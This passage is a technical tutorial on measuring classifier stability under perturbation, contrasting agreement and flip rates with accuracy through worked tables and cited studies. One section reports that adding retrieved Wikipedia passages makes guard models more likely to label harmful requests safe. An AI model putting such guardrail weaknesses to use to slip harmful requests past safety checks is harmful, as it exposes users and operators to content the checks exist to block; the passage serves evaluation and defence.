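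2. **Watch out for caching.** Some services store an answer and return it when the same request arrives again, which would make a model look perfectly repeatable. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns researchers to account for this.
3. **Mix the clean and perturbed runs.** If all the clean runs take place on Monday and all the perturbed ones on Tuesday, a silent update to the model could look like an effect of the perturbation.
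4. **Use at least five runs per model.** Ayyagari recommends this minimum for judges. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) cautions that an estimate from two runs is itself uncertain, and that an average over models hides large differences. In its data, the number of flips ranged from 0 for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 32 for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

The share of inputs whose output *ever* changes also grows with the number of runs. If a model gives its less common answer to an input 10% of the time, two runs will differ with probability 18%, but ten runs will include both answers with probability 65%. An "ever changed" figure from ten runs therefore isn't comparable with a flip rate from single pairs of runs.

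#### When the perturbation really is to blame

Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, measured the effects of repeating a run and of slightly changing the request on the same 150 tasks, which required language models to call software tools correctly. Over ten runs at temperature 0, only 0.7% to 2.7% of the tasks ever switched between pass and fail. With small changes to the request, such as removing extra spaces or adding a generic instruction, the typical variation in matched scores was 11 to 58 times as large as between repeat runs.

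The models' average accuracy barely changed, because the perturbations mostly affected which tasks passed rather than how many. Repeatability didn't predict robustness either. Of the two Llama models in the audit, the smaller was more repeatable but more sensitive to the perturbations. These are pass/fail results on tool use rather than class labels, but the design would work equally well for a classifier.

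In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a language model sorted research questions by what had become of them. Two repeat runs agreed with the original on 96.7% and 93.3% of the outcomes, with kappas of 0.95 and 0.91. Rewording the prompt lowered kappa to 0.68, and replacing the label names with neutral codes lowered it to 0.57. Since the repeat runs agreed so closely, most of the drop must have come from the prompt changes.

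### Step 7: Report the result

A reader can interpret an agreement score only if the report states:

- **The model and its settings,** including the version, prompt, temperature and number format where these apply.
- **The inputs,** with their number, their source and the share that the model assigned to each class.
- **The perturbations,** with their exact settings, the number of copies per input and the result of the label check.
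- **The reference,** whether it was the clean output, the previous frame or all pairs of variants.
- **What counted as a match,** such as the same top class or the same top-five list, and how the tester treated unreadable outputs.
- **The score for each perturbation,** as a raw share before any division by a reference model.
- **The method of combining them,** with the weights behind any mean, and the share of inputs stable under every perturbation.
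- **Agreement for each class,** grouped by clean output, with the number of inputs in each group. Kappa is optional, but it needs these numbers beside it.
- **A confidence interval,** and whether the tester resampled inputs or pairs.
- **Repeat-run disagreement,** with the number of runs, even if it was zero.

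## Reading the score beside accuracy

An agreement score of 93% means that 7% of the outputs changed. It doesn't show whether those changes made the outputs better or worse, or how many of the unchanged outputs were right. Finding out either requires labels. With labels, a tester can sort every pair of clean and perturbed inputs into one of five cells. The agreement score and the accuracy on the clean and perturbed inputs are each sums of some of these cells.

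### The five cells

We assume that the perturbation preserves the label, so both inputs in a pair have the same correct answer. Each letter is the share of pairs in that cell.

| Cell | Clean output | Perturbed output | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and unchanged | right | the same | $a$ |
| Right to wrong | right | wrong | $b$ |
| Wrong and unchanged | wrong | the same | $c$ |
| Wrong to right | wrong | right | $d$ |
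| Wrong to another wrong class | wrong | different, but also wrong | $e$ |

If the classifier has only two classes, the last cell is empty, because the only alternative to a wrong output is the right one. The usual figures are:

- clean accuracy: $a + b$
- perturbed accuracy: $a + d$
- agreement score: $a + c$
- flip rate: $b + d + e$

Subtracting clean accuracy from perturbed accuracy gives

$$(a + d) - (a + b) = d - b$$

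so the change in accuracy is the share of wrong-to-right flips minus the share of right-to-wrong flips. It follows that

$$|d - b| \;\leq\; b + d \;\leq\; \text{flip rate}.$$

A model that flips on 7% of inputs can't gain or lose more than 7 points of accuracy. But a small change in accuracy doesn't imply few flips, because flips from right to wrong cancel flips from wrong to right. A classifier that is 90% accurate both before and after a perturbation may have changed none of its outputs or as many as 20% of them.

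Comparing clean accuracy with the agreement score is also informative:

$$(a + b) - (a + c) = b - c$$

If the agreement score is higher than the clean accuracy, the difference is therefore a minimum for $c$, the share of errors that the perturbation left in place. The agreement score is normally higher. It exceeded the accuracy in all 28 combinations of network and dataset for which Kalita and Singh report reference values, so using it as an estimate of accuracy would have given too high a figure every time.

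These relations depend on the perturbation preserving the correct label. If it changes the correct label for a share $q$ of the pairs, an output can become wrong without changing, and accuracy can change by up to the flip rate plus $q$.

The first relation also saves labelling work. The change in accuracy depends only on flips, so a tester with 1,000 unlabelled inputs and 70 flips can measure the change by labelling only those 70. This doesn't give the accuracy itself or replace the label check.

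### The classifier with one answer

A program that returns the same class for every input has an agreement score of 100%, because all its pairs fall into the two unchanged cells. Its accuracy also stays the same under any label-preserving perturbation, so measuring the drop in accuracy won't reveal the problem. The accuracy itself usually will, because it equals the frequency of the chosen class, which is 10% on a test set with ten equally common classes.

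When one class dominates, a classifier that ignores its input can score well on both accuracy and agreement. Suppose 1% of payments are fraudulent and a fraud filter approves every payment. Its accuracy is 99% on both clean and perturbed inputs, and its agreement score is 100%, but it never catches any fraud. Breaking agreement down by predicted class doesn't reveal the problem, because the filter never predicts fraud. Recall, the share of inputs from each true class that the classifier labels correctly, does reveal it. The filter's recall is 100% for legitimate payments and 0% for fraud.

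Few real classifiers are this bad, but many rarely predict a rare class, and their agreement scores can benefit in the same way.

### Two models with opposite rankings

Here is an invented comparison between two models on the same 1,000 inputs:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Right and unchanged | 850 | 690 |
| Right to wrong | 50 | 10 |
| Wrong and unchanged | 80 | 290 |
| Wrong to right | 10 | 5 |
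| Wrong to another wrong class | 10 | 5 |
| **Clean accuracy** | 90% | 70% |
| **Perturbed accuracy** | 86% | 69.5% |
| **Drop in accuracy** | 4 points | 0.5 points |
| **Agreement score** | 93% | 98% |

X is right far more often than Y on both clean and perturbed inputs, so if all errors are equally bad, X is the better choice for any mixture of the two. But Y has the higher agreement score and the smaller drop in accuracy, so someone who saw only those two figures in a robustness report would choose Y.

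Y does keep more of its right outputs than X under the perturbation, losing 1.4% of them while X loses 5.6%. But Y also keeps 290 of its 300 original errors, and each of these raises its agreement score as much as a right output would. Y could overtake X in accuracy under a harsher perturbation, but only if the perturbation lowered X's accuracy by over 20 points more than Y's, since X starts 20 points ahead. The tester would have to plot perturbed accuracy against perturbation strength to find out whether that happens within the range expected in use.

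A tester should also check whether a drop in accuracy could be due to chance. McNemar's test does this by comparing only the number of right-to-wrong flips with the number of wrong-to-right flips. If the perturbation had no overall effect on accuracy, a split at least as uneven as X's 50 to 10 would almost never occur, but one at least as uneven as Y's 10 to 5 would occur about 30% of the time.

### Error in the worst case

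The same problem arises when the tester considers the worst permitted perturbation instead of a single one. The classifier's robust error is the share of inputs for which it gives a wrong output at some point within distance $r$ of the input, including the input itself.

Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, split these failures into two regions. The error region contains the inputs whose clean output is wrong. The margin area contains every input whose output can be changed by some perturbation within distance $r$. These inputs lie close to the decision boundary, the surface that separates inputs with different predicted classes. "Margin" here refers to distance between inputs, not the gap between a model's raw scores.

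The regions overlap, since an input can be both misclassified and close to the boundary. Counting each failure once gives

$$\text{robust error} = \Pr[\text{clean output wrong}] + \Pr[\text{clean output right, but some perturbation flips it}].$$

The five cells give an equivalent sum for a single perturbation. X is wrong on at least one member of the pair for 15% of inputs, with 10% wrong when clean and another 5% wrong only when perturbed. For Y, the total is 31%, with 30% wrong when clean and 1% wrong only when perturbed. A worst-case agreement test measures only the margin area. It doesn't detect errors far from the boundary, or any errors by the constant classifier, which has no boundary.

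As $r$ shrinks, the margin area disappears and the robust error falls to the ordinary error rate, so for very mild perturbations most failures are mistakes on clean inputs. Reducing the number of flips can then do little to lower the robust error of a classifier like Y, which is wrong on 30% of clean inputs.

Requiring stability over too large a distance creates the opposite problem. Chowdhury and Urner prove that if $r$ is even slightly too large for the data, the classifier with the lowest robust error can disagree with the most accurate one on half of all inputs. Suppose half the inputs sit at position 0 on a line and belong to one class, while the other half sit at position 2 and belong to another. A boundary at position 1 gives perfect accuracy and no robust error for any $r$ up to 1. At $r = 1.1$, however, the ranges of permitted perturbations overlap around position 1. An output there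 can match only one of the classes, so every classifier fails on at least half of the inputs. A constant classifier fails on exactly half, so no classifier has a lower robust error.

### Flips that cancel out

Accuracy can hide a great deal of instability. In *GUI-Perturbed*, Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) tested three models that find items on web pages. Each model received a screenshot and an instruction, such as to click on the "Submit" button, and returned a click position, which counted as a hit if it landed on the right item. Each of the 390 tasks had a direct instruction that named the item and a relational one that described where it was, such as above the "Email" field. Each model did every task under both instructions, with and without written reasoning, which makes 4,680 comparisons for each perturbation.

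| Perturbation | Outcomes that changed | Hit to miss | Miss to hit | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New page style and button order | 698 (14.9%) | 378 | 320 | −1.2 points |
| Zoom to 70% | 726 (15.5%) | 485 | 241 | −5.2 points |
| Smaller text | 500 (10.7%) | 267 | 233 | −0.7 points |

Restyling and zooming changed almost the same number of outcomes, but zooming lowered accuracy more than four times as much. The contrast is even clearer for one of the models, GTA1. On relational instructions, each perturbation changed 21.5% of its outcomes, but its accuracy rose by 0.3 points with restyling and fell by 7.9 points with zooming.

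Accuracy can also stay the same when a model loses many correct answers. Shrinking the text left another model, UI-TARS-1.5, at 35% accuracy on relational instructions, but 14.1% of its outcomes changed. It must therefore have lost about one in five of its correct answers and gained the same number on other tasks.

Wang and colleagues use "flip rate" for the share of outcomes that changed between hit and miss, so it measures changes in correctness rather than in output. In the five-cell table it is $b + d$, which leaves out moves from one wrong class to another. A model that clicked on a different wrong button every time would have a flip rate of zero. This definition suits the task, because a correct click has to move when the layout changes, and comparing raw positions would count that move as a fault. But it means these figures are not directly comparable with ordinary flip rates.

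The effect of the new styles on accuracy is uncertain. If the 4,680 comparisons were independent, a split as uneven as 378 to 320 would occur by chance about 3% of the time. But the same 390 tasks recur in all twelve combinations of model, instruction type and reasoning mode, so the comparisons are not independent and the evidence is weaker than the 3% figure suggests. Wang and colleagues tested each combination separately and found a significant drop in only one of the twelve under the new styles, compared with nine under the zoom.

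Flips from right to wrong and from wrong to right often cancel when a perturbation mainly affects near-ties. If about half of the close decisions were right, reshuffling them leaves about as many right. Disagreement between repeat runs can also be split nearly evenly between the two kinds of flip, since running a model again on the same inputs doesn't change its expected accuracy.

The effect of flips on accuracy also depends on the model's clean accuracy. A model that is 90% accurate has nine right outputs for every wrong one, so its accuracy stays level only if the perturbation corrects wrong outputs at nine times the rate at which it makes right ones wrong. At 50% accuracy, equal rates are enough. Perturbations are therefore more likely to lower the accuracy of a strong model than a weak one, even if both have the same flip rate.

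### Working backwards from published figures

Reports often give clean accuracy, perturbed accuracy and the agreement score without the five cells. For a classifier with two classes, these three figures are enough to recover the rest, starting with

$$a = \frac{\text{clean accuracy} + \text{perturbed accuracy} + \text{agreement score} - 1}{2}.$$

With more than two classes, a prediction can also flip from one wrong answer to another. The share of inputs where this happens is unknown, so the accuracy drop and the flip rate give only a range for the share that flip from right to wrong. If accuracy drops by $\delta$, that share lies between $\delta$ and half the sum of $\delta$ and the flip rate.

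Two models can change the same share of their answers but lose different amounts of accuracy. In Zhao and Yang's public-health study, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-Nano each changed about 19.5% of their answers when a false health claim came before each question, but Qwen's accuracy fell by 6 points and GPT's by 8. Zhao and Yang conclude that GPT lost more correct answers, while Qwen switched more often between incorrect ones.

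GPT may have lost more correct answers than Qwen, but these figures don't show that it did. The share of answers that flipped from right to wrong could be anywhere from 6% to 12.8% for Qwen and from 8% to 13.8% for GPT. If Qwen lost 12% and gained 6%, while GPT lost 9% and gained 1%, Qwen would have lost more correct answers despite its smaller drop in accuracy. The two drops also differ by only 6 questions out of 300 for each model.

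Qwen and GPT differ more clearly on individual tasks. Nearly all of Qwen's loss came from one task, judging a tweet's attitude to COVID-19 vaccines, where its accuracy fell by 19 points. Its accuracy on medical exam questions rose by 2 points. GPT's accuracy fell by 4 to 11 points on each of the three tasks.

Changes in accuracy on different tasks can cancel out in the average, just as flips can cancel out within a task. Replacing medical terms with everyday words left GPT's average accuracy at 66.0%, but accuracy fell 2 points on research questions and rose 1 point on each of the other two tasks. With 100 questions per task, at least four answers must have changed, and the real number could be much higher.

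### Flips that follow a pattern

When the direction of flips depends on the class, overall accuracy can also be misleading. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) studied guardrails, or guard models, which check whether requests to a language model and its responses are safe. Many systems add retrieved documents to a user's request to help the model answer it. The perturbation added five Wikipedia passages, which should not change whether the request is harmful.

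She and her colleagues tested five guardrails on 6,795 harmful requests and 1,569 safe ones. The safe requests came from two collections designed to detect guardrails that block too much.

| | Harmful requests | Safe requests |
|---|---|---|
| Average flip rate | 10.9% | about 14% |
| Share of flips from right to wrong | 72% | 33% |

The added text made the guardrails more likely to answer "safe", which was wrong for the harmful requests but often corrected a mistake on the others. She et al. suggest that guardrails may associate ordinary informational text with safe content, or that they default to "safe" when a longer input makes them uncertain. Llama Guard 4, the worst affected, changed its judgement on 24% of the harmful requests. About 90% of those changes were from right to wrong, so the share of harmful requests it missed must have risen by about 19 percentage points.

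Such a bias may not show up in overall accuracy. Suppose the added text lowers a guardrail's accuracy by 7 points on harmful requests and raises it by 5 points on safe ones. On a test set with five harmful requests for every seven safe ones, overall accuracy wouldn't change. If 95% of the requests were safe, as they might be in an ordinary service, overall accuracy would rise by more than 4 points even though the guardrail let more harmful requests through. For a classifier like this, the tester needs to count the flips in each direction separately for each true class.

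The flip rate was also a poor guide to whether a change improved or reduced accuracy. As the number of added passages rose from one to ten, Llama Guard 3's flip rate barely changed, but the share of flips that went from right to wrong rose from 50% to 75%. On harmful requests, its gains and losses almost cancelled out with one passage, but with ten the losses were three times as large as the gains.

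One attempted remedy, telling the guardrails to ignore retrieved documents, lowered the flip rate for three of the five when they judged requests, but raised the right-to-wrong share of flips for four of them. Another, letting GPT-oss-120B reason for longer, lowered its flip rate by only about half a point but considerably reduced the right-to-wrong share of its flips. A developer who compared only flip rates would have seen the first remedy's benefit but missed most of the second's.

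There were no labels for the guardrails that judged responses. Their average flip rate was 8.4% over 54,179 responses to the harmful requests. She and colleagues labelled a sample of 150 flips by hand, 30 from each guardrail, and found that 64% were from right to wrong. If the sample is representative, accuracy fell by about 2 points, though sampling error alone means the drop could be between 1 and 4 points. Labelling only flips let them estimate the change in accuracy with a small number of labels.

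### Stable but wrong

The clearest real example of a classifier like model Y is one trained on retinal scans. Kalita and Singh trained only the final layer of ResNet-18 on OCTMNIST. The network classified 62.9% of the test scans correctly, but its output stayed the same in 91.3% of the comparisons with perturbed copies.

The difference of 28.4 points is the minimum size of the wrong and unchanged cell. It is slightly inflated because the 2-degree rotation has no effect on these small images. Without that rotation, the agreement score is 89.6% and the minimum is 26.7%. On average, at least 72% of the network's wrong outputs stayed the same under a perturbation that did change the image. The six other networks that Kalita and Singh trained in this way had similar results, with accuracies between 57% and 66% and agreement scores of 92–94%. Training the final layer for longer didn't help.

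#### The part played by class frequencies

The scans fall into four classes: three diseases and "normal". In the training data, 47% of the scans were normal and only 8% showed drusen, which are deposits under the retina. The test set contained equal numbers of scans from each class.

A network trained on imbalanced data learns to predict the common classes when an input is ambiguous. ResNet-18 recognised only 12% of the drusen scans, which made up a quarter of the test set, so its errors on them account for 22 of its 37 percentage points of error. Its wrong outputs on drusen scans were as stable as its other outputs, because a small perturbation seldom changes the prediction when the network strongly favours another class.

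Kalita and Singh tested this explanation in three ways. They measured the gap between accuracy and their consistency score, which also reflects changes in confidence.

1. **Different test images.** On a second set of scans with the same class frequencies as the training data, ResNet-18's gap was 12.8 points instead of 30.1.
2. **Corrected scores.** To each class's raw score they added $\log(\pi_{\text{test}}/\pi_{\text{train}})$, where $\pi$ is the frequency of the class in the test or training data. This raises the score for drusen by 1.14 and lowers the score for normal scans by 0.64. Over 33 runs, some of them with fully retrained networks, average recall for drusen rose from 14% to 53% and the average gap shrank from 26.4 points to 16.2.
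3. **A deliberate imbalance.** They removed most of the bird and cat images from the training data for CIFAR-10, then tested on the usual balanced set.

The third test gives the most direct evidence, because only the training frequencies changed:

| Bird and cat training images kept | Overall accuracy | Recall for birds and cats | Agreement on birds and cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 86.3% | 77% | 87% |
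| 10% | 82.1% | 48% | 81% |
| 2% | 74.9% | 9% | 82% |

Recall for the two rare classes, birds and cats, fell by 68 points, but agreement on them fell by only 5. Someone monitoring the agreement score would hardly have noticed that the classifier could no longer recognise them.

For the retinal scans, correcting for class frequencies removed about 40% of the gap, and Kalita and Singh leave the rest unexplained. Retraining the whole network narrowed the gap but did not close it. They suggest treating a large gap as a reason to check class frequencies and recall, not as a measure of reliability in itself. That seems right, since the gap is negative for almost any classifier whose error rate is higher than its instability.

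### Whether agreement is a separate quality

Classifiers can rank differently on stability and accuracy, which is one reason to report agreement even when the tester has labels. Hendrycks and Dietterich give these results for three networks. The last three columns are relative to AlexNet, which scores 100, and lower is better in every column.

| Network | Clean error (%) | Error on corrupted images | Flips of the top class | Changes in the top-five list |
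|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 66.9 | 78.6 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalization | 25.8 | 81.6 | 65.1 | 80.5 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 72.8 | 87.0 |

Batch normalization rescales the signals inside a network during training. Hendrycks and Dietterich report that it made VGG-19 more accurate on corrupted images but less robust to perturbations. The network's top-five list did become less stable, but its top class flipped slightly less often. Batch normalization reduced flips under noise and increased them when the image moved sideways. The difference between ResNet-18 and plain VGG-19 is more consistent, since ResNet-18 is more accurate on corrupted images but less stable in both its top class and its top-five list.

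Some of the differences in ranking in these comparisons, however, may come from the perturbations rather than from the distinction between accuracy and agreement. The corrupted images were heavily damaged, while the stability tests used mild changes and mostly compared neighbouring frames. The results for GTA1 are better evidence because they compare changes in outcome with changes in accuracy on the same pairs. Developers can also improve both qualities at once. The larger network ResNeXt-101 did better than ResNet-50 on both corrupted-image accuracy and stability.

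A stronger argument is that accuracy leaves out things that matter to users. If a perturbation worsens 378 outcomes and improves 320 others, the gains and losses usually fall on different people. Two applicants with nearly identical documents may get different decisions, even though the overall error rate is the same. Accuracy also doesn't change when an output flips from one wrong class to another, which could matter if one wrong diagnosis leads to a harmless follow-up test and the other to surgery. When a classifier tracks something over time, such as a patient's yearly scans, a flip can look like a change in the disease, whereas a constant error doesn't create a false trend.

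None of this justifies reporting agreement alone, because the easiest way to raise it is to ignore more of the input, and errors that persist when the input is perturbed count as agreement. She et al. use the flip rate as their main measure because it needs no labels, but they acknowledge that robustness alone doesn't fully describe a guardrail's safety, so they also checked the direction of the flips. Agreement is a reasonable way to choose between two models of similar accuracy, or to find inputs that deserve attention, but using it to choose between X and Y would be a mistake.

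### Which figure answers which question

The right figure depends on what the tester wants to know. "All inputs" in the last column means one label for each clean input.

| Question | Figure | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| How often will users see a different output? | Flip rate | None |
| How often will the output be right under this perturbation? | Perturbed accuracy, $a + d$ | All inputs |
| Does the perturbation lower accuracy? | $b - d$, with McNemar's test | Flipped pairs only |
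| What share of right outputs does it spoil? | $b/(a+b)$ | All inputs |
| How often is the classifier right both times? | $a$ | All inputs |
| How many errors does the perturbation leave unchanged? | $c$, or at least the agreement score minus clean accuracy | All inputs |
| Is the classifier failing on a particular class? | Recall for each class, clean and perturbed | All inputs |
| Does the perturbation push outputs towards one class? | Flips by direction within each true class | Flipped pairs only |

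If there is room for only one figure, the best choice for most purposes is the share of inputs on which the classifier is right both before and after the perturbation. This share is 85% for X and 69% for Y, and a constant classifier can't raise it above the frequency of the class it always predicts. But it doesn't distinguish a classifier that is often wrong from one that is often unstable, and these need different remedies. Publishing the five counts for each true class is most useful, because readers can then calculate every figure in the table.

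## Using agreement to judge single predictions

Someone using a classifier often has to decide whether to act on a single output. Running the classifier on several perturbed copies of the input shows how easily that output changes. But even if the output never changes, that alone doesn't show it is probably right.

A prediction's staying the same when the input is perturbed is valid but usually weak evidence that it is right. In the invented comparison above, Model X was right on 900 of 1,000 clean inputs. Of the 930 outputs that stayed the same under perturbation, 850 were right. Knowing that an output stayed the same therefore raises the chance that it is right only from 90% to 91.4%, because most outputs stay the same anyway. A change is more informative, but 50 of the 70 clean outputs that changed were also right.

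### The chance that a prediction survives measurement error

Sometimes the stability of a decision matters in itself. Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, give the example of an insurer that uses a classifier to decide who is eligible for a product. If a rejected applicant challenges the decision, the insurer can better defend it by showing that slightly different details would have led to the same result. The insurer could also check every decision in advance and have a person review those that small changes would alter.

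Their measure is the probability that the prediction survives the input's own measurement uncertainty:

$$R(x) = \Pr_{\varepsilon \sim p_x}\big[f(x+\varepsilon) = f(x)\big]$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a random error and $p_x$ is the distribution of errors for the input $x$. This distribution can differ between inputs. For example, a temperature sensor may be less precise in hot weather. To estimate $R(x)$, the tester writes a program that generates many plausible errors, adds each one separately to $x$, and counts how often the output stays the same.

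Scher and Trügler applied this to a neural network that uses ten weather variables to predict whether visibility at Graz airport in Austria is below 10 kilometres. Their weather data included ten alternative estimates for every time step, which show how uncertain each variable is and how the errors in different variables are correlated. The survival probability was close to 1 for many predictions and at least 0.5 for all of them.

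#### Why distance is not enough

Another way to score a single prediction is to find the nearest adversarial example and measure how far away it is. This works poorly for accidental errors. Suppose a simple rule predicts fog only if humidity is above one threshold and wind speed is below another. The errors in the two measurements are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of one unit each. Consider two inputs for which the rule predicts fog:

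- The first is one unit from the humidity threshold and very far from the wind threshold. An error changes the output 16% of the time, so the survival probability is 84%.
- The second is one unit from both thresholds. Now either error can change the output, and the survival probability is $0.84 \times 0.84$, or about 71%.

The nearest adversarial example is one unit away in both cases. Distance also doesn't depend on how large the errors are likely to be. A humidity sensor with half the error would raise the first input's survival probability to 98% without moving the threshold. Scher and Trügler compared the two measures on three datasets and found that their rankings of the predictions partly differed.

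#### Computing the probability

Scher and Trügler recommend sampling only for inputs with few features, because random draws can't cover a large space. This seems too pessimistic for estimating the probability that the output stays the same. With 10,000 draws, the standard error of that estimate is at most half a percentage point, regardless of the number of features. The harder problem with photographs is describing realistic errors across thousands of pixels.

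Classifiers built from decision trees can be assessed without sampling. Schweimer and Scher (2022), in *Quantifying probabilistic robustness of tree-based classifiers against natural distortions*, use the fact that a decision tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold. The thresholds divide the input space into boxes, and every input in a box gets the same output. Adding up the probability that the true input lies in each box with the same output as $x$ gives $R(x)$ exactly, provided the errors follow a suitable distribution. But the number of boxes grows quickly, and ten features with five thresholds each produce about 60 million. Schweimer and Scher therefore suggest counting only the boxes in a region around the input, which changes the result by at most one percentage point if the region covers 99% of the probability.

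Recent work on "robustness quantification", such as *Robustness Quantification for Discriminative Models* (Lassance and De Bock, 2026), measures robustness to changes in the probability distribution that the model assumes rather than in the input.

Like the agreement score, Scher and Trügler's measure ignores whether the prediction is correct.

### What a flip requires

Kalita and Singh examined whether stability provides any information about correctness that the clean output doesn't already provide. They start with the margin, the gap between the two highest raw class scores. If a classifier gives three classes the raw scores (4, 2, 1), the margin is 2.

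1. For the output to flip, another class has to make up at least 2 points on the leader.
2. It can do so if the leader's score falls, its own score rises, or both. The sizes of these two changes must add up to at least 2.
3. We measure the size of the whole change in raw scores by squaring the change for each class, adding the squares and taking the square root. The smallest change that closes the gap splits the work equally, with the leader losing 1 point and the runner-up gaining 1. Its size is $\sqrt{1^2+1^2} = \sqrt{2}$.
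4. A flip therefore needs a change of at least $2/\sqrt{2}$, which is also $\sqrt{2}$.

The same reasoning works for any scores. If $\gamma$ is the margin and $\Delta$ is the list of changes in the raw scores, a flip requires

$$\gamma \leq \sqrt{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert.$$

A perturbation that shifts the scores by (−0.5, +0.5, 0) gives the new scores (3.5, 2.5, 1) and has a size of about 0.71. Multiplying that size by $\sqrt{2}$ gives 1, which is less than the margin of 2, so the perturbation can't change the predicted class. A shift of (−1, +1, 0) gives (3, 3, 1), a tie, and any larger shift in that direction changes the prediction.

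The condition is necessary but not sufficient. A shift of (0, 0, +2) is larger than the one that produced the tie, but it gives (4, 2, 3), and the first class still has the highest score.

### Why stability mostly repeats the model's confidence

Whether an output flips depends on the margin, which the clean output already contains, and on how the perturbation moves the raw scores. Perturbing the input can therefore add information about correctness only if the scores of right and wrong predictions tend to move differently when their clean scores are the same. Kalita and Singh prove that if they move alike, no combination of stability and clean scores can detect errors better than the best possible use of the clean scores alone.

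The usual measure of how well a score separates right predictions from wrong ones is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5, and a score that ranks every right prediction above every wrong one has an AUROC of 1. For example, if three right predictions have scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.5, the right prediction has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

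The standard baseline is the model's confidence, the probability it gives to its predicted class. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed this baseline in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, though they warn that the probability is misleading when viewed in isolation. A model can be right on only 80% of the predictions to which it gives 95% confidence. AUROC isn't affected by this mismatch because it depends only on the order of the scores.

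Kalita and Singh sorted the images in each of 84 test runs into ten groups, so that images in the same group had similar margins. Within these groups, the size of the change in raw scores separated right from wrong predictions with an average AUROC of only 0.515. The perturbations changed the scores of right and wrong predictions by almost the same amount, and whether a prediction flipped depended mostly on its margin.

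#### The comparison with confidence

They then compared confidence with a blended consistency score:

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}S + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-D)$$

The agreement score for one image, $S$, is the share of the six mild perturbations that leave the output unchanged. $D$ is the average amount by which the model's confidence changes. If one of the six perturbations flips the output and $D$ is 0.06, $S$ is 0.83 and $C$ is 0.89.

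The comparison covered 201 evaluations, each testing one model on one dataset with one random seed. For the "frozen" networks, Kalita and Singh kept the pretrained inner layers fixed and trained only a new final layer. The table gives the average AUROC for detecting errors on clean images.

| Models | Evaluations | Confidence | Consistency score | Agreement alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen convolutional networks | 48 | 0.876 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
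| Frozen vision transformers | 36 | 0.891 | 0.855 | 0.707 |
| Networks trained fully on CIFAR-10 | 42 | 0.920 | 0.904 | 0.781 |
| Varied set of 13 frozen networks | 39 | 0.865 | 0.778 | 0.704 |
| Groups of five final layers | 36 | 0.851 | 0.786 | 0.678 |

Agreement is informative, since every figure in the last column is well above 0.5, but confidence does better in every row. For the frozen convolutional networks, the consistency score did worse than confidence by 0.057 (95% interval 0.043 to 0.073). It also took 8 to 15 times as long to compute, because each image needs seven runs instead of one.

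Agreement alone does so poorly partly because six perturbations give only seven possible values, and most images have the highest. Agreement can't rank the predictions that stay the same under all six.

Agreement did not expose confident mistakes, which are often the most harmful. Among predictions with a confidence of at least 90%, agreement had an AUROC of 0.508, while the margin reached 0.773. Adding agreement and the change in confidence to a detector that already used confidence and the margin changed its AUROC by only 0.001. Stronger perturbations gave worse results. On the fully trained networks, the consistency score fell from 0.903 at the mildest of five strengths to 0.755 at the strongest.

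The extra runs can be useful if the tester averages the outputs instead of checking whether they match. On the same networks, averaging the model's probabilities over mirrored and slightly shifted copies gave an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.920 for ordinary confidence. This contradicted Kalita and Singh's prediction that no score of this kind would beat confidence on clean images. However, *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* (2026) reports that averaging can hurt the classification of medical images. The method relies on the average output over altered copies being close to the clean output, and this assumption failed systematically.

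#### How an under-trained model can score well

A blended score can also make a poor model look stable. Kalita and Singh compared a final layer trained for only 50 steps with a fully trained one on CIFAR-10. They also tested a version made erratic by randomly dropping 90% of the inputs to its final layer on each run.

| Final layer | Accuracy | Average confidence | Agreement | Consistency score |
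|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 92.1% | 96.3% | 0.943 | 0.955 |
| Under-trained | 79.3% | 25.5% | 0.909 | 0.945 |
| Erratic | 42.9% | 50.8% | 0.249 | 0.477 |

The under-trained model spread its probability almost evenly over the ten classes. When every class has a low probability, a small perturbation can hardly change the highest one, so $D$ is close to zero and the second half of the score is close to its maximum. The consistency score differs from the fully trained model's by only 0.01, although accuracy is 13 points lower. Comparing average confidence with accuracy reveals the problem but requires labels.

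Another weakness is that $D$ compares the highest probability before and after the perturbation, even if the two belong to different classes. A switch from "cat" at 60% to "dog" at 60% counts as no change in confidence. As a result, the blend raised the erratic model's score from 0.249 to 0.477. Anyone who uses a score like this should report its two parts separately.

### When perturbing the input does help

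Stability can add information when something has distorted the clean output. Kalita and Singh tested the 14 fully trained networks on CIFAR-10-C, which contains CIFAR-10 images with 19 types of damage. Across all 19 types, the consistency score was slightly worse than confidence (0.828 against 0.835), but on the four types of random noise it beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11.

Noise made the networks overconfident, with average confidence 38 percentage points above their accuracy. Blurring a noisy image removes some of the noise, so if the prediction then changes, the noise probably caused the original prediction. A consistency score that used only the blur reached 0.878 on these images, compared with 0.753 for the margin.

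The difficulty is knowing when to rely on this. On blurred images, the consistency score was about 0.04 worse than the margin, so a developer who used it everywhere would lose accuracy in some conditions to gain it in others. Kalita and Singh tried to solve this by training a detector to combine confidence with the stability measures. Its benefit on noisy images depended on what it had seen in training:

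| Labelled images used to train the detector | Gain in AUROC on noisy images |
|---|---|
| The same type of noise | 0.13 |
| Data including other types of noise | 0.067 |
| Clean images only | 0.009 |
| Types of damage other than noise | 0.002 |

The gain nearly disappeared when the detector had not been trained on noise. For blur, adding the stability measures to a detector trained on other types of damage lowered its AUROC by 0.046. Developers can therefore expect these measures to help only with kinds of shift they have already observed and labelled.

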